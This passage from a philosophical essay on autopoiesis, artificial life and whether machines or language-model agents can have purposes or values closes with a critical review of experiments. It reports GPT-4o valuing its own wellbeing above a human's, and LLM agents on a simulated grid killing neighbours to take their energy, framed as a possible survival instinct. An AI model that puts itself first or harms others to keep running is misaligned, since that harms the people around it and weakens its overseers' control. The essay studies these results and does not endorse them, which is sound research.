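3. Every link, bonded or free, has the same chance of disintegrating into substrate at each step.

Substrate, catalysts and free links move about at random, while bonded links stay where they are. Substrate can pass through a single layer of bonded links, but catalysts and free links cannot. So when a chain closes around a catalyst, substrate can still enter, but the free links made inside can't leave. They drift around until a link in the boundary disintegrates and one of them fills the gap.

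Disintegration limits how large the cell can grow. A ring needs about ten links to enclose any space, and Varela, Maturana and Uribe found that no ring lasts unless each link's chance of disintegrating is below about 0.01 per step. At that rate, a ring of ten loses a link every ten steps on average, while a ring of thirty loses one about every three. Repair is slow because substrate has to drift in and meet the catalyst, and the new link then has to drift to the gap. If everything on the grid stopped moving and changing, the ring would keep its shape, but the researchers would call it a crystal, not an autopoietic system.

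More than twenty years later, McMullin and Varela (1997) programmed the model again and found that it needed a rule that the original description had left out. They found the rule, chain-based bond inhibition, in the unpublished code of an early version. It stops free links from bonding to each other near an existing chain. Without it, links inside the cell tend to bond to each other, which stops them from moving to the gaps they would repair. The three published interactions alone are therefore not enough to produce a self-repairing cell.

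Varela, Maturana and Uribe also gave a six-point key for deciding whether a system is autopoietic. The system must have an identifiable boundary and components, and the interactions of those components must explain what it does. The boundary must hold together through the properties of its own components, and the system must produce those components and all the others. Nothing in the simulated cell produces the catalyst, so the cell meets the last criterion only because the key exempts permanent components that are needed to produce the rest.

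The exception might also cover a robot that rebuilt its whole body apart from a factory-made controller, if the controller was permanent and necessary for the rebuilding. A living cell has no such component, since it makes the enzymes that catalyse its reactions. When the simulated ring falls apart, its catalyst is undamaged and another ring may form around it. Similarly, a robot's controller remains after the robot loses its habits.

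### Identity without a membrane

The key starts with a boundary, but the boundary may not have to be a membrane. *Autocatalysis, Autopoiesis, and the Opportunity Cost of Individuality* (Kliska and Nehaniv, 2024) simulates branching structures that float in three-dimensional space and have no inside. One kind of particle turns food into building material and divides in two by consuming two pieces of that material. Chemical bonds hold each structure together, and two structures can pass through each other like tangled branches.

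Kliska and Nehaniv used a test proposed by McMullin to find out whether such a structure has its own identity. They put two identical structures in the same container and let them interact. If each keeps producing itself as a separate individual, the structures are autopoietic. If they lose their individuality, they are merely autocatalytic, meaning that their components help to make more of the same components without maintaining a distinct unit. Kliska and Nehaniv coloured the particles, without affecting the chemistry, to trace where each one came from.

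They began with a chemistry that was clearly only autocatalytic and blocked reaction pathways one by one until the structures stayed distinct. They call the division between the structures a "metabolic boundary" because it depends on which particles take part in which production process. This supports Varela's later view that autonomy in general doesn't require a physical boundary. It also makes it easier to imagine an artificial system with its own identity but no skin or shell.

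However, the autopoietic structures were less suited to their environment than the autocatalytic ones. An engineer or evolutionary algorithm that rewarded only growth or survival in that container would probably have favoured the autocatalytic structures, which lacked individuality. This result comes from one artificial chemistry, but it is a reason to doubt that machines will become self-producing simply because people select them for performing well.

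### Cells that move towards food

The 1974 cell cannot move, because its boundary is made of links that stay in place. Its behavior also doesn't change when it is in danger, since no rule makes links form faster when a gap opens. The cell therefore produces itself but lacks adaptivity, the capacity to counteract a drift towards the limits of what it can survive.

Takashi Ikegami and Keisuke Suzuki later added three rules to a model of this type and obtained a cell that moves up a chemical gradient without a separate sensor. The general reason is that, even under the original rules, a cell can repair its boundary only with material that has come in through it. The concentration outside therefore directly affects the cell's upkeep, and once the cell can move, the process that maintains it can also influence where it goes.

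To count as adaptive, a cell's movement up a gradient must depend on how well the cell is maintaining itself. A cell might drift towards food simply because more reactions occur on the side with more substrate. It would then drift the same way whether it was thriving or about to break up, so the drift would not be adaptive.

In 2010, Matthew Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo published a simulated protocell with this dependence built in. In most models of bacterial chemotaxis, receptors for particular chemicals control how often the bacterium tumbles into a new direction, whether or not those chemicals are feeding it. In the protocell, the state of the metabolism controls the tumbling, so the protocell tends to keep swimming while its metabolism is running well and to change direction when it isn't.

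A cell that relies on its metabolism to guide its movement pursues different things from one that relies on a receptor. Suppose a chemical is similar enough to sugar to activate the receptor but cannot be digested. The receptor-guided cell will swim towards it, while the metabolism-guided cell gets no benefit and moves on. The metabolism-guided cell will also tend to leave water containing something that interferes with digestion. If it already has plenty of one food, it may ignore another, because more food would make little difference to it.

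The advantage is greatest when the metabolism changes. In a 2012 follow-up, Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo showed that when a protocell acquires a new metabolic pathway, its behaviour can respond to the new food immediately, without first evolving a matching receptor. By leading the protocell to places where the pathway is useful, this behaviour can also help the pathway to spread. The protocell could not go wrong in quite the same way as the mutant animal that seeks out poison because an inherited signal marks it as good, since a poison that slowed the protocell's metabolism would also drive it away.

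The model also helps with an objection to adaptivity. In *Strange (mental) machines*, Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands ask how a simple organism could evaluate its own condition. If it does so through changes in its structure, they argue, those changes seem to need evaluating in turn, without end. They also doubt that we should still speak of a mind if blind mechanisms are enough. The protocell avoids the regress because its metabolism affects its swimming without any part of the cell forming a judgment. But this is a blind mechanism, so the model shows how regulation can work, not why it would mean anything to the cell.

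Relying on metabolism also has a drawback, because a metabolism can register a toxin only after the toxin has begun to affect it, whereas a receptor can detect it earlier. Barandiaran and Moreno's argument that regulation has to be partly separate from what it regulates applies here. An animal that uses both can act early and still be corrected by its metabolism when the receptor's signal is wrong.

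These protocells have a standard that fits their situation much better than that of the simulated bacterium that minimizes expected free energy. The same is true of the similar model Barandiaran and Egbert used to define norm-following. No one has to list the protocells' preferences, because what is good for them depends on which reactions keep their metabolism running. But a programmer still wrote those reactions, and the food is simulated.

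### Separating self-production from cognition

In a 2004 article, Bourgine and Stewart rejected the older view that whatever produces itself is already cognitive, with an example on each side.

Bourgine and Stewart's first example is a three-dimensional model related to the 1974 cell. Its membrane keeps losing components, and material made inside the cell repairs the holes. They count it as autopoietic but not as cognitive, because it has no sensations that trigger actions. Their other example is the table-top robot, which meets their definition of cognition but doesn't make any part of itself. They propose that a system is alive if it is both autopoietic and cognitive.

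Froese and Ziemke reply that an arbitrary extra limit on the robot would matter only to the experimenter. This shows that the definition is too easy for robots to meet. It does not refute the other half of the argument, which Froese and Ziemke largely accept, since they require adaptivity as well as self-production.

The limit on a simulated cell is harder to dismiss as arbitrary. If its ring breaks beyond repair, the cell no longer exists, and no experimenter has to declare that it has failed. But the programmer chose the probability that a link disintegrates, and if it were zero, a closed ring would last forever without any production inside. This probability resembles the term that makes robot habits fade, but it applies to every link on the grid, so it is more like a law of the cell's world than a requirement placed on the cell.

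Bourgine and Stewart's proposal about life implies that a gradient-climbing cell is alive if it really produces itself and its surroundings trigger movements that keep it within its limits. Most people would say that something is wrong here, and they would probably question the word "really".

### Whether the program makes a cell or represents one

Varela, Maturana and Uribe thought that the cell on the grid was autopoietic. They defined autopoiesis by relations among processes and held that different components can realize the same organization. In their view, any space could replace physical space and any elements with suitable properties could replace molecules, so they wrote that "within this universe" such systems satisfy the autopoietic organization. Varela (1997), in *Patterns of Life*, still described building artificial living things as a way to prove competing claims about life,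 even though he had by then restricted autopoiesis to molecular systems.

It is hard to say what makes the links. A catalyst in a test tube changes how the molecules around it react, but on the grid the program checks which elements are next to a catalyst, removes two substrate elements and writes a link in their place. The computer's memory then stores the link, and the power supply keeps the memory working, in the same way whether or not the ring is intact. The physical processes that maintain the simulated cell are therefore mostly those of the computer, which does not depend on the cell.

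Those who think a simulated cell produces itself can reply that real molecules also depend on physical laws they did not make and do not maintain. On this view, the program plays the role of physics and is no more an outside producer than electromagnetism is. This reply works for events inside the simulation, where one element's position does determine whether another comes into existence. But a person can stop, copy or edit the program, and it runs on a machine that has its own physics. The claim that the cell produces itself is therefore true of the simulated pattern but not of the machine that runs it.

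Margaret Boden's 1999 article *Is Metabolism Necessary?* brings energy into the dispute. She distinguishes three senses of "metabolism", which give different answers about artificial life:

| Sense of metabolism | Simulated creatures | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Depending on energy to exist | Could be alive, since computers use power | Could be alive |
| Having and managing an energy supply of one's own | Excluded | Some could be alive |
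| Building and maintaining one's own body through exchanges of energy | Excluded | Excluded if they are not biochemical |

Boden thinks the strongest sense of metabolism is the one that matters for life. The 1974 cell has no metabolism in this sense, because it uses no energy to make a link. The computer uses energy to run the simulation, but it would also use energy to simulate an empty grid. Boden's distinction explains why the simulated cells, which build their bodies without using energy, seem deficient in the opposite way to the light-seeking robots, which move real bodies that they don't build.

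Her conclusion is about life, so it affects values only if values require life. A theorist who ties value to any kind of precarious self-maintenance could accept that a simulated cell isn't alive and still ask whether it has something at stake. But for enactive theorists, energy matters to having something at stake as well as to being alive. A real cell has to do work to stay intact, whereas in the simulation both the breakdown and the repair are lines in a program.

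Some theoretical biologists go further and argue that a computer can't even simulate autopoiesis completely. They build on Robert Rosen's work on systems that produce the catalysts for their own reactions, which he thought no Turing machine could simulate. If they are right, the 1974 program must leave something out, and the obvious candidate is the production of the catalyst, which nothing in the program makes. The argument is disputed, and critics don't need a claim this strong, because even a perfect simulation of a cell could fail to be a cell.

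### A Turing machine that closes on itself

The case against simulated cells concerns what they are made of and how they use energy. A more general objection is that computers cannot be autonomous because someone else determines what they do. In *Mind in Life*, Evan Thompson contrasts living cells, animals and ant colonies with an automatic bank machine, which people design and control from outside. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, reply on Maturana's behalf that a system's own structure always determines how it responds, and that in this sense the bank machine determines its own behaviour as much as the cell does. Pressing a button on a tape recorder, for example, only triggers what the recorder is built to do.

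That reply applies to every physical system, so it makes self-determination trivial. Thompson's contrast is about why a system has its structure. People built the bank machine to serve customers, whereas a cell's structure results largely from the cell's own activity.

Mario Villalobos and Joe Dewhurst defended computers more directly in 2017, arguing that a physical Turing machine meets two criteria that classical enactive theory sets for autonomy, operational closure and structural determinism. A Turing machine's head reads a symbol on a tape, writes a symbol in its place, moves one square and changes its internal state. What it reads affects what it writes, and what it writes and how it moves affect what it reads later, so the tape closes a loop between the machine's output and its input.

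The loop resembles Maturana's account of the nervous system. According to Villalobos and Ward, he thought an organism's sensors and muscles form a circuit that closes through the environment. The organism's movements change what it senses, which in turn changes how it moves. If this is enough to make a nervous system operationally closed, it is hard to see why computing alone should exclude the Turing machine.

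But the same argument is too broad. It also applies to Jonas's torpedo, which has a closed loop because its steering changes what its sensors detect. The Turing machine is not closed in the stricter sense, which requires processes to produce and maintain one another, because its tape and head do not produce or maintain each other. Villalobos and Dewhurst have found an inconsistency in theories that use the looser sense for brains and the stricter one for machines. Enactive theorists can remove it by requiring mutual maintenance in both cases, but they would then have to show that the nervous system meets this requirement.

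Villalobos and Dewhurst also suggest that someone could design a precarious Turing machine. Fragility is easy to add, as the robot with the explosive shows, but the machine would count only if its computing helped to preserve the parts that did the computing. For example, a controller might have to schedule its own cooling and the replacement of its failing memory. Nothing about computation rules this out, so Villalobos and Dewhurst's claim that computers aren't necessarily controlled from outside still stands, even if their Turing machine is not fully autonomous.

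Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues find it ironic that Maturana and Varela's ideas helped turn cognitive science away from the computer as a model of the mind, yet the recent return to their original theory can be seen as a return to a new form of computationalism. Earlier computationalists thought that a mind operates on symbols that represent the world, whereas the newer view requires only regular mechanisms, which organisms and machines could share.

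### Do cells have purposes?

The arguments so far count against the simulated cell because it lacks something that a living cell has. Villalobos and Ward question whether the living cell has purposes either. We don't say that a river intends to reach the sea or that a flame values oxygen, and they ask what entitles us to describe a bacterium differently. They compare enactive theory, which starts from our experience of having purposes and extends it to other living things, with Maturana's autopoietic theory, which treats life like any other natural phenomenon, without attributing goals, choices or standards to it.

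Their main argument is that closure cannot explain how an organism could be directed towards its world. A circle, unlike an arrow, has no beginning, end or direction. Thompson agrees with Maturana that perception and action form a circle with no natural starting point. An observer can say that the process begins with a sensation and ends with a movement, but could just as well say the reverse. The circle also has no direction, because the environment is only one part of it, and nothing in the circle singles out that part as the one at which the rest is aimed.

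Thompson's explanation is that an organism's body makes it respond to some features of the environment and not others. Sucrose becomes food only in relation to a bacterium's metabolism. Villalobos and Ward answer that selective interaction is common among nonliving things too. A candle flame depends on oxygen and is unaffected by argon, and the water in a mug takes up material from the tea leaves but not from the bag. They concede that closure and selectivity might together produce directedness that neither produces alone, but they think enactive theorists need to explain how.

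Part of the explanation may be that the parts of a sensorimotor loop fare differently when the loop fails, even though they may be equal as links in a chain of causes. If a bacterium can't find sugar, it falls apart and the water remains. This gives a reason, independent of the observer's point of view, to describe the interaction as better or worse for the bacterium and not for the water. But a flame also goes out while the air remains, so the difference establishes at most which part's continuation is at issue.

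The case for purposes must rest on adaptivity as well as self-production. Villalobos and Ward mention adaptivity but choose not to review it, and this is the weakest point in their argument. Moreno and colleagues distinguished cells from flames because cells do work to counteract particular threats. The protocell whose metabolism controls its swimming regulates its relation to its surroundings in a way that no flame does. Villalobos and Ward's supporters can still describe this regulation in purely mechanical terms, and they would say that the description leaves nothing out. So adaptivity offers a reply to the comparison with flames, but it does not resolve the general doubt about whether any mechanism has purposes.

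Villalobos and Ward do not claim to have shown that Maturana was right, and they allow that other grounds might justify the enactive view. If they are right about closure, a robot would lack purposes, but so would a bacterium, and making the robot more like the bacterium would not supply them. Whether a machine produces itself or regulates its own upkeep would still be a question about how it works, but we would no longer treat the answer as evidence that anything matters to it.

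Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin's radical enactivism, which Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues describe, falls between these two positions. It holds that simple organisms find no meaning in anything, but that their behaviour is directed and subject to biological norms. A fly can avoid an obstacle correctly or incorrectly without the obstacle meaning anything to it. Hutto and Myin trace the fly's directedness mainly to its evolutionary history. On this view, a newly programmed simulated cell would lack norms, however well it repaired itself, because it lacks such a history. That seems a poor fit for the cases here, because a self-repairing ring can fail to maintain itself on its first run.

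### The autogen

The biological anthropologist Terrence Deacon tries to explain how purpose could begin in chemistry without assuming it from the start. His model, the autogen, is simpler than a cell and combines two processes that occur separately in nature. In one, molecules catalyse each other's formation, so they multiply rapidly until the raw material runs out. In the other, molecules assemble themselves into a shell, as viral proteins do, until too few are left to continue.

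In an autogen, the catalysis produces shell molecules as a by-product. Shells therefore tend to form where the catalysts are most concentrated and to enclose some of them. The enclosed reactions stop when their raw material runs out. If the shell later breaks in a place with fresh material, the reactions restart and produce new catalysts and a new shell. Catalysis and shell formation would each normally destroy the conditions they need, but together they preserve those conditions. Deacon, Srivastava and Bacigalupi present the model in an account of how regulated chemistry arose at the origin of life.

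They also consider an autogen whose behaviour depends on its surroundings. If molecules of raw material stick to the shell and weaken it, the shell will tend to open where the catalysts have raw material to act on and stay closed elsewhere. This is a very simple form of regulation, and it helps the autogen persist although no part of it was put there to measure anything.

The autogen is less like a flame than the 1974 cell is. A flame burns until its fuel is gone, whereas an autogen stops and keeps what it needs to start again. But a closed autogen does nothing, so it isn't continuously producing itself and, in Jonas's terms, doesn't have to keep going in order to exist. Either organisms' constant activity is less important to purpose than Jonas believed, or the closed autogen has only the potential for purposes, as a dried-out tardigrade might.

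Like an inactive autogen, a robot with a flat battery can start again. But people made the casing that protects the robot's controller, whereas the autogen's shell is produced by the activity it protects. A machine could come closer to the autogen by using its last reserves of energy to build whatever it would need to survive a shutdown and restart when energy returned. It would not be alive by Boden's strongest standard, but its ability to restart would depend on what it had built.

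The objection that Froese and Taguchi raised against simulated agents also applies to the autogen. Someone can predict from the chemistry alone when the shell will open, and adding that the autogen "aims" to persist doesn't improve the prediction. Deacon's supporters can answer that the goal lies in how the two processes constrain each other and isn't an additional force. Villalobos and Ward could accept all of that answer and still decline to call the result a purpose.

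Chemists could in principle make an autogen from ordinary molecules. This would settle whether it was a model or an instance, because real molecules would have to find each other and a real shell would hold or leak. The autogen would be artificial, but it would rebuild itself without a programmer deciding that it had. Deacon would still disagree with Villalobos and Ward about whether its shell could open at the wrong time, or only at a time after which no more autogens formed.

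## Large language models and agents built on them

Unlike a simulated cell, which produces itself but does little else, a large language model can write essays and computer programs but makes none of the hardware or software it runs on. When researchers make it choose between outcomes, it gives fairly consistent answers about money, politics and whose lives matter more. If values come from self-production, these answers can't express the model's own values, however consistent they are.

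### What training fixes and what a conversation changes

A language model takes in text and calculates how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is. A program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The calculation depends on the model's parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. The parameters start out random. During training, a program compares the model's prediction with the token that came next in a real text and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens. Developers then train the model further to produce answers that people, or other models, rate highly. For recent "reasoning" models, they also reward written chains of reasoning.

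After training, a language model's parameters stay the same until the developer changes them again, so only the text changes during a conversation. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) compares the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

Engineers turn a language model into an agent by giving it memory software and tools. The memory software saves summaries and adds them back to the model's input when they are relevant. With tools, the model can run programs, search the web or send commands to other services, and it receives the results as text. It can also write a plan, criticize its own work and exchange messages with other models. Such an agent can work for hours after a single instruction because the result of each step serves as the prompt for the next.

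### Checking the conditions of agency

Barandiaran and Almendros ask whether large language models meet the enactive conditions for agency that Barandiaran had proposed with Di Paolo and Rohde: individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry. They acknowledge that the models easily qualify under other theories, such as those that define having a mind as drawing inferences from representations of the world. But they conclude that the models lack individuality and normativity and have only partial interactional asymmetry. Some of their premises describe limitations that agents in 2026 no longer have.

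An individual, in the required sense, sustains itself and sets its own boundary. People build, power and repair everything a language model needs, and it is hard to say whether the individual would be the parameters, the text or the hardware. The parameters are fixed operations for transforming whatever text arrives, and the text comes partly from the user. The hardware works the same way whether it is running this model, another program or nothing. Barandiaran and Almendros add that a model's activity doesn't directly affect the model. That is not quite true of an agent with long-term memory, because the notes it writes can change what it does later. But the notes don't help maintain the parameters or the server, so the agent still doesn't sustain itself.

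They argue that a model lacks normativity because it isn't precarious and doesn't set its own goals. People choose the loss function, the measure of error that its training reduces. They also observe that models didn't notice their own mistakes unless someone asked them to check, but this is out of date. Reasoning models often reject a step halfway through a calculation and try another, and coding agents run their programs, read the error messages and fix the fault without a reminder. However, these are failures at a task, and the agent is no worse off if its program never works.

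The loss function matters less than Barandiaran and Almendros suggest. It plays no part after training, and a standard that comes from elsewhere can still be a system's own, as an animal's inherited body temperature is. The lack of precariousness is the better argument against language models having standards of their own, because nothing in a model deteriorates when it fails.

Barandiaran and Almendros give two reasons why a large language model's behaviour looks so purposeful. They call it "purpose-structured" because the model learned from texts that people wrote for their own purposes, and "purpose-bound" because later training keeps it within limits people find acceptable.

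The agents of 2026 differ most from earlier models in interactional asymmetry. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a language model as reactive because a prompt sets it going and it rolls downhill towards the next token. They grant that a model working on its own output can partly reshape the slope. An agent that decides which file to open, which test to run and when to ask its user a question controls much of what it will receive next. It has this control even if someone else gave the first instruction, just as an employee can act on a job that a manager assigned. Such an agent regulates its coupling with its surroundings, but not according to norms that it generates. Agents have sometimes exceeded their instructions, but this doesn't show that they generate their own norms, because an agent can break a rule while pursuing the goal someone gave it.

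Barandiaran and Almendros prefer to call a language model an "interlocutor automaton", or a library that talks. It works automatically but isn't autonomous. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026), an enactive study of how people interact with chatbots, also denies that the models have true linguistic agency. It concludes that people must therefore work harder to sustain the exchange, by finding an adequate prompt and judging whether the reply meets the standards of the situation. This makes a conversation with a chatbot a poor candidate for an interaction with norms of its own, since only the person needs the conversation to succeed, even though the chatbot can also ask for clarification.

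### Algorithmic mimicry

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues from biology that no algorithm can be an agent, however large it is or however much data it learns from. He bases this on three differences between organisms and algorithms:

- Organisms manufacture themselves, so they have the goal of staying alive without anyone having given it to them.
- An organism's code and its matter are inseparable, whereas engineers design computers to keep software as independent of hardware as possible.
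- Organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce and ambiguous and most problems are ill-defined. An algorithm's world consists of well-defined data.

Jaeger would drop the term "AI agent". He predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come out of a biological laboratory.

Jaeger's claim about large and small worlds has held up least well. He listed common-sense knowledge and ill-defined situations among the things algorithms cannot deal with, but Barandiaran and Almendros report that language models have since passed tests of common sense designed to be particularly hard for them. An agent that has to work out what a vague request means, using contradictory web pages, faces ambiguity by any ordinary standard. Jaeger could reply that all of this reaches the agent as tokens, but a bacterium's world reaches it as molecules touching its surface,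 and he doesn't think that makes its world small.

He also argues that an algorithm's goals always come from outside, from the people who provide its instructions, objectives and data. This argument has the same weakness as the one from the loss function.

The separation of software from hardware is a more serious problem for language models than for robots. A robot can restart after its battery runs flat, but it can still lose its only body. A language model is a file that can run on thousands of machines at once, and wiping one machine doesn't affect the copies on the others.

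Jaeger's term "mimicry" is also more convincing about a model's needs than about its abilities, because a program that mimics hunger doesn't need food, whereas one that mimics addition really does add. Evidence that models can do more than he expected therefore doesn't show that anything is at stake for them.

### Preferences between outcomes

Researchers who think language models have values usually cite the models' choices as evidence. A choice that seems to express a value could reflect a stable preference, meaning only that the model consistently chooses the same way, or a goal that nobody intended the model to have. The model could also be imitating what people write about such choices. Or the choice could be subject to a norm that the system depends on for its continued existence, as enactive theory requires. These explanations can overlap, but evidence for one is often poor evidence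 for another.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property, and the model could answer only "A" or "B". For most experiments, they put each question to the model ten times, and they presented the options in both orders. They then gave every outcome a utility, with an average μ and a variance σ², so that the probability of choosing x over y was

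P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If two outcomes' average utilities differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the outcome with the higher average about 84% of the time.

More capable models fitted this formula better. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of options formed a cycle, in which the model chose x over y, y over z, and z over x. A model that chose at random would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity. When the researchers asked the models open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

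Mazeika and colleagues report some preferences that no developer is likely to have wanted. In their results, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They conclude that value systems have emerged in these models in a meaningful sense.

Part of this result comes from how Mazeika and colleagues asked the questions. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o ranked the lives of people from different countries when it had to use a four-point scale with no midpoint, but consistently valued them equally when the scale had a neutral midpoint. Mazeika and colleagues knew that a model without a clear preference often answers "A" every time, or "B" every time, whatever the order of the options. They treated this as indifference and averaged over both orders, which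 improved the fit. But averaging can't show whether a model would have declined to rank two groups of people if allowed to.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) compares the values that models state in the abstract with their choices in concrete scenarios. The agreement between the two depended on where neutral answers were allowed. Allowing them for the abstract questions substantially increased agreement. Allowing them in the scenarios instead reduced it to nearly zero or below, because many models consistently chose "Depends" or "Equal Preference".

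A model's task also affects its choices. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, made while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The models ranked 50 outcomes in broadly the same order across these conditions, but the exchange rates between outcomes shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A shift of that size could change a rate of ten lives for one to about four for one, or twenty-five for one. Mazeika and colleagues had found stable utilities when their questions followed long extracts from software projects, but those extracts were unrelated to the choices.

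More capable models were not more consistent across tasks. When Trhlik and colleagues had the models rank countries on traits such as beauty and democracy, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its rankings significantly in 33 of 60 comparisons between tasks, while the smallest model did so in 15. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also reports that the order of a model's preferences is relatively stable but their intensity is not.

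People's preferences also depend on context, so these results don't show that the models lack preferences. But they undermine the claim that a model places one fixed value on a life. The broad ordering is the best candidate for a stable preference.

### Whether preferences motivate anything

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether seven language models work harder for outcomes they prefer, as a hungry rat usually works harder for food than one that has just eaten. They fitted utilities to each model's choices, and these predicted new choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%. They then asked the model to write an essay, a grant abstract or a report on a technical failure, or to translate a Chinese text, for a competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of other models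 judged pairs of entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

Zhou and Ackerman also varied the instructions in other ways, to check that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges could tell:

| First version of the prompt | Second version | How often the first version won |
|---|---|---|
| Prize the model had ranked high | Prize it had ranked low | 51.2% |
| Appeal to make an effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
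| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Prize that would cause harm | No prize | 40.5% |

The models therefore had room to improve, but they didn't do better work for outcomes they had consistently chosen. Harmful prizes did make their work worse, even though these prizes were just as imaginary as the others. This counts against the objection that the models treated the sponsor as a fiction, and that a person might not try harder for an imaginary donation either. Zhou and Ackerman had picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so training may explain the worse work. A model's ranking of outcomes seems to describe how it answers questions about them better than it describes what it will work for.

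*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found that twenty models from ten providers had similar preferences when they had to carry out the tasks they chose. Mazeika and colleagues had also found that the utilities of more capable models resemble one another, and they suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. That would explain why models from competing companies prefer the same tasks. Doing one task instead of another does nothing to keep any of these models running, so the similarity probably doesn't come from a shared need.

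*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes a more direct test of imitation. The model reads that people prefer one invented currency to another, for example that they would rather have 26 Tanas than 28 Tenits. It then chooses between a safe amount of one currency and a lottery with an even chance of paying 10 Tanas or 10 Tenits. If it accepts a safe 5 Tanas, it gives up half of the lottery's expected value. It might do this out of caution, so it is also offered 5 Tenits for comparison. A model that accepted only the Tanas would be giving up a measurable amount to satisfy a preference, even though it had only read about other people's taste and had no use for either currency.

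### Agents that can die on a grid

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, made an agent's continued presence in a simulation depend on its actions. Language models controlled agents on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. An agent used 2 units of energy to move, 1 to stay put and 150 to reproduce. An energy source provided 50 units. The program removed any agent that ran out of energy. Agents could share energy or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The instructions included these rules but did not tell the agents to survive.

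The agents gathered energy, and when it was plentiful they reproduced. Masumori and Ikegami then placed two agents next to each other with 20 units each and no source of energy. In some trials they added one sentence to the instructions, telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. In a separate experiment, they told an agent to collect treasure to the north, either by a safe route or across poison that would soon kill it. The results for six of the eight models were:

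| Model | Attacked the other agent | Attacked when told it was a game | Pursued treasure by the safe route | Pursued treasure across poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 100% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83.3% |

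Every rate is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per condition. GPT-4o's 83.3% would then be five attacks in six trials, so the smaller differences mean little.

Masumori and Ikegami describe the attacks as evidence of genuine survival instincts, but say it is still unclear whether such behaviour is real goal formation or sophisticated pattern matching. The results in the table are hard to reconcile with a single drive to survive. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed to get energy in half of its trials but always headed into the poison, while Claude 3.5 Haiku usually avoided the poison, never attacked, and gave energy away in 83.3% of trials. Avoiding the poison may also have served the task, because a dead agent can't collect treasure. The three models that always complied advanced 6.7 cells on average across the poison, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe route, perhaps because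 they died on the way.

The sentence about a game is the most informative part of the experiment. It changed only the description of the situation. Energy costs stayed the same, and an agent that ran out of energy still disappeared, yet GPT-4o attacked less. Masumori and Ikegami think this drop suggests that GPT-4o had been fighting in earnest before, but the change in behaviour fits a model that continues each story as a person might. They themselves trace the behaviour to human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival. That accounts well for a goal that nobody deliberately gave the agents, but it explains the goal as imitation.

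The agents had something to lose only in a limited sense. When an agent runs out of energy, its series of notes and actions ends, so the series' continuation depends on what the agent does. But the model that chose those actions is undamaged and would answer the next request in the same way. The designers could also stop agents from dying by deleting a line of the program.

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that autonomous agents could one day receive resources and support only if they fitted in with society. This could give an agent a more substantial need than any agent on the grid has. For example, an agent might have to earn money to replace the failing disks that held the only copy of its model. If it stopped earning, it would eventually lose the model and, with it, the ability to earn. A robot that had to replace its own worn parts would have a similar need.

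### Ten agents with one model

Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) asked in an earlier study, *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, whether identical agents would become different by interacting. They scattered ten agents over a grid of 50 by 50 cells. All used the same model, Meta's Llama 2, and none started with a personality or any memories. At each of 100 steps, an agent sent a message to any others within five cells, rewrote a short summary of its situation, and decided where to move.

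Takata and colleagues gave the agents the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a 93-question personality test, before and after the simulation. Nine agents had the same type at the start, but by the end there were five types, including four "inspectors" and three "commanders". In further runs, fewer types appeared when the agents couldn't exchange messages, so communication seems to have contributed to the differences. The test is a crude measure, however. The agents' initial scores on most of its scales were near the middle, where changing a few answers is enough to change the type.

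The agents came to differ from one another, but they didn't become individuals in the enactive sense. They differed only in their names, positions, summaries and messages. If someone had swapped two agents' summaries, the agents would probably have swapped personalities too. The program kept the summaries separate, and the agents did nothing to maintain that boundary.

The agents also acquired a goal that nobody had given them. At the first step, one agent wrote that it had no specific objective. By the last step, its summary described an alliance of ten agents looking for hidden treasure with rotating leadership. The grid was empty, but the agents had made up caves, hills, trees and treasure in their messages, and these inventions had spread from one agent to another. The most likely source is stories in the training text. Finding nothing did not harm the agents.

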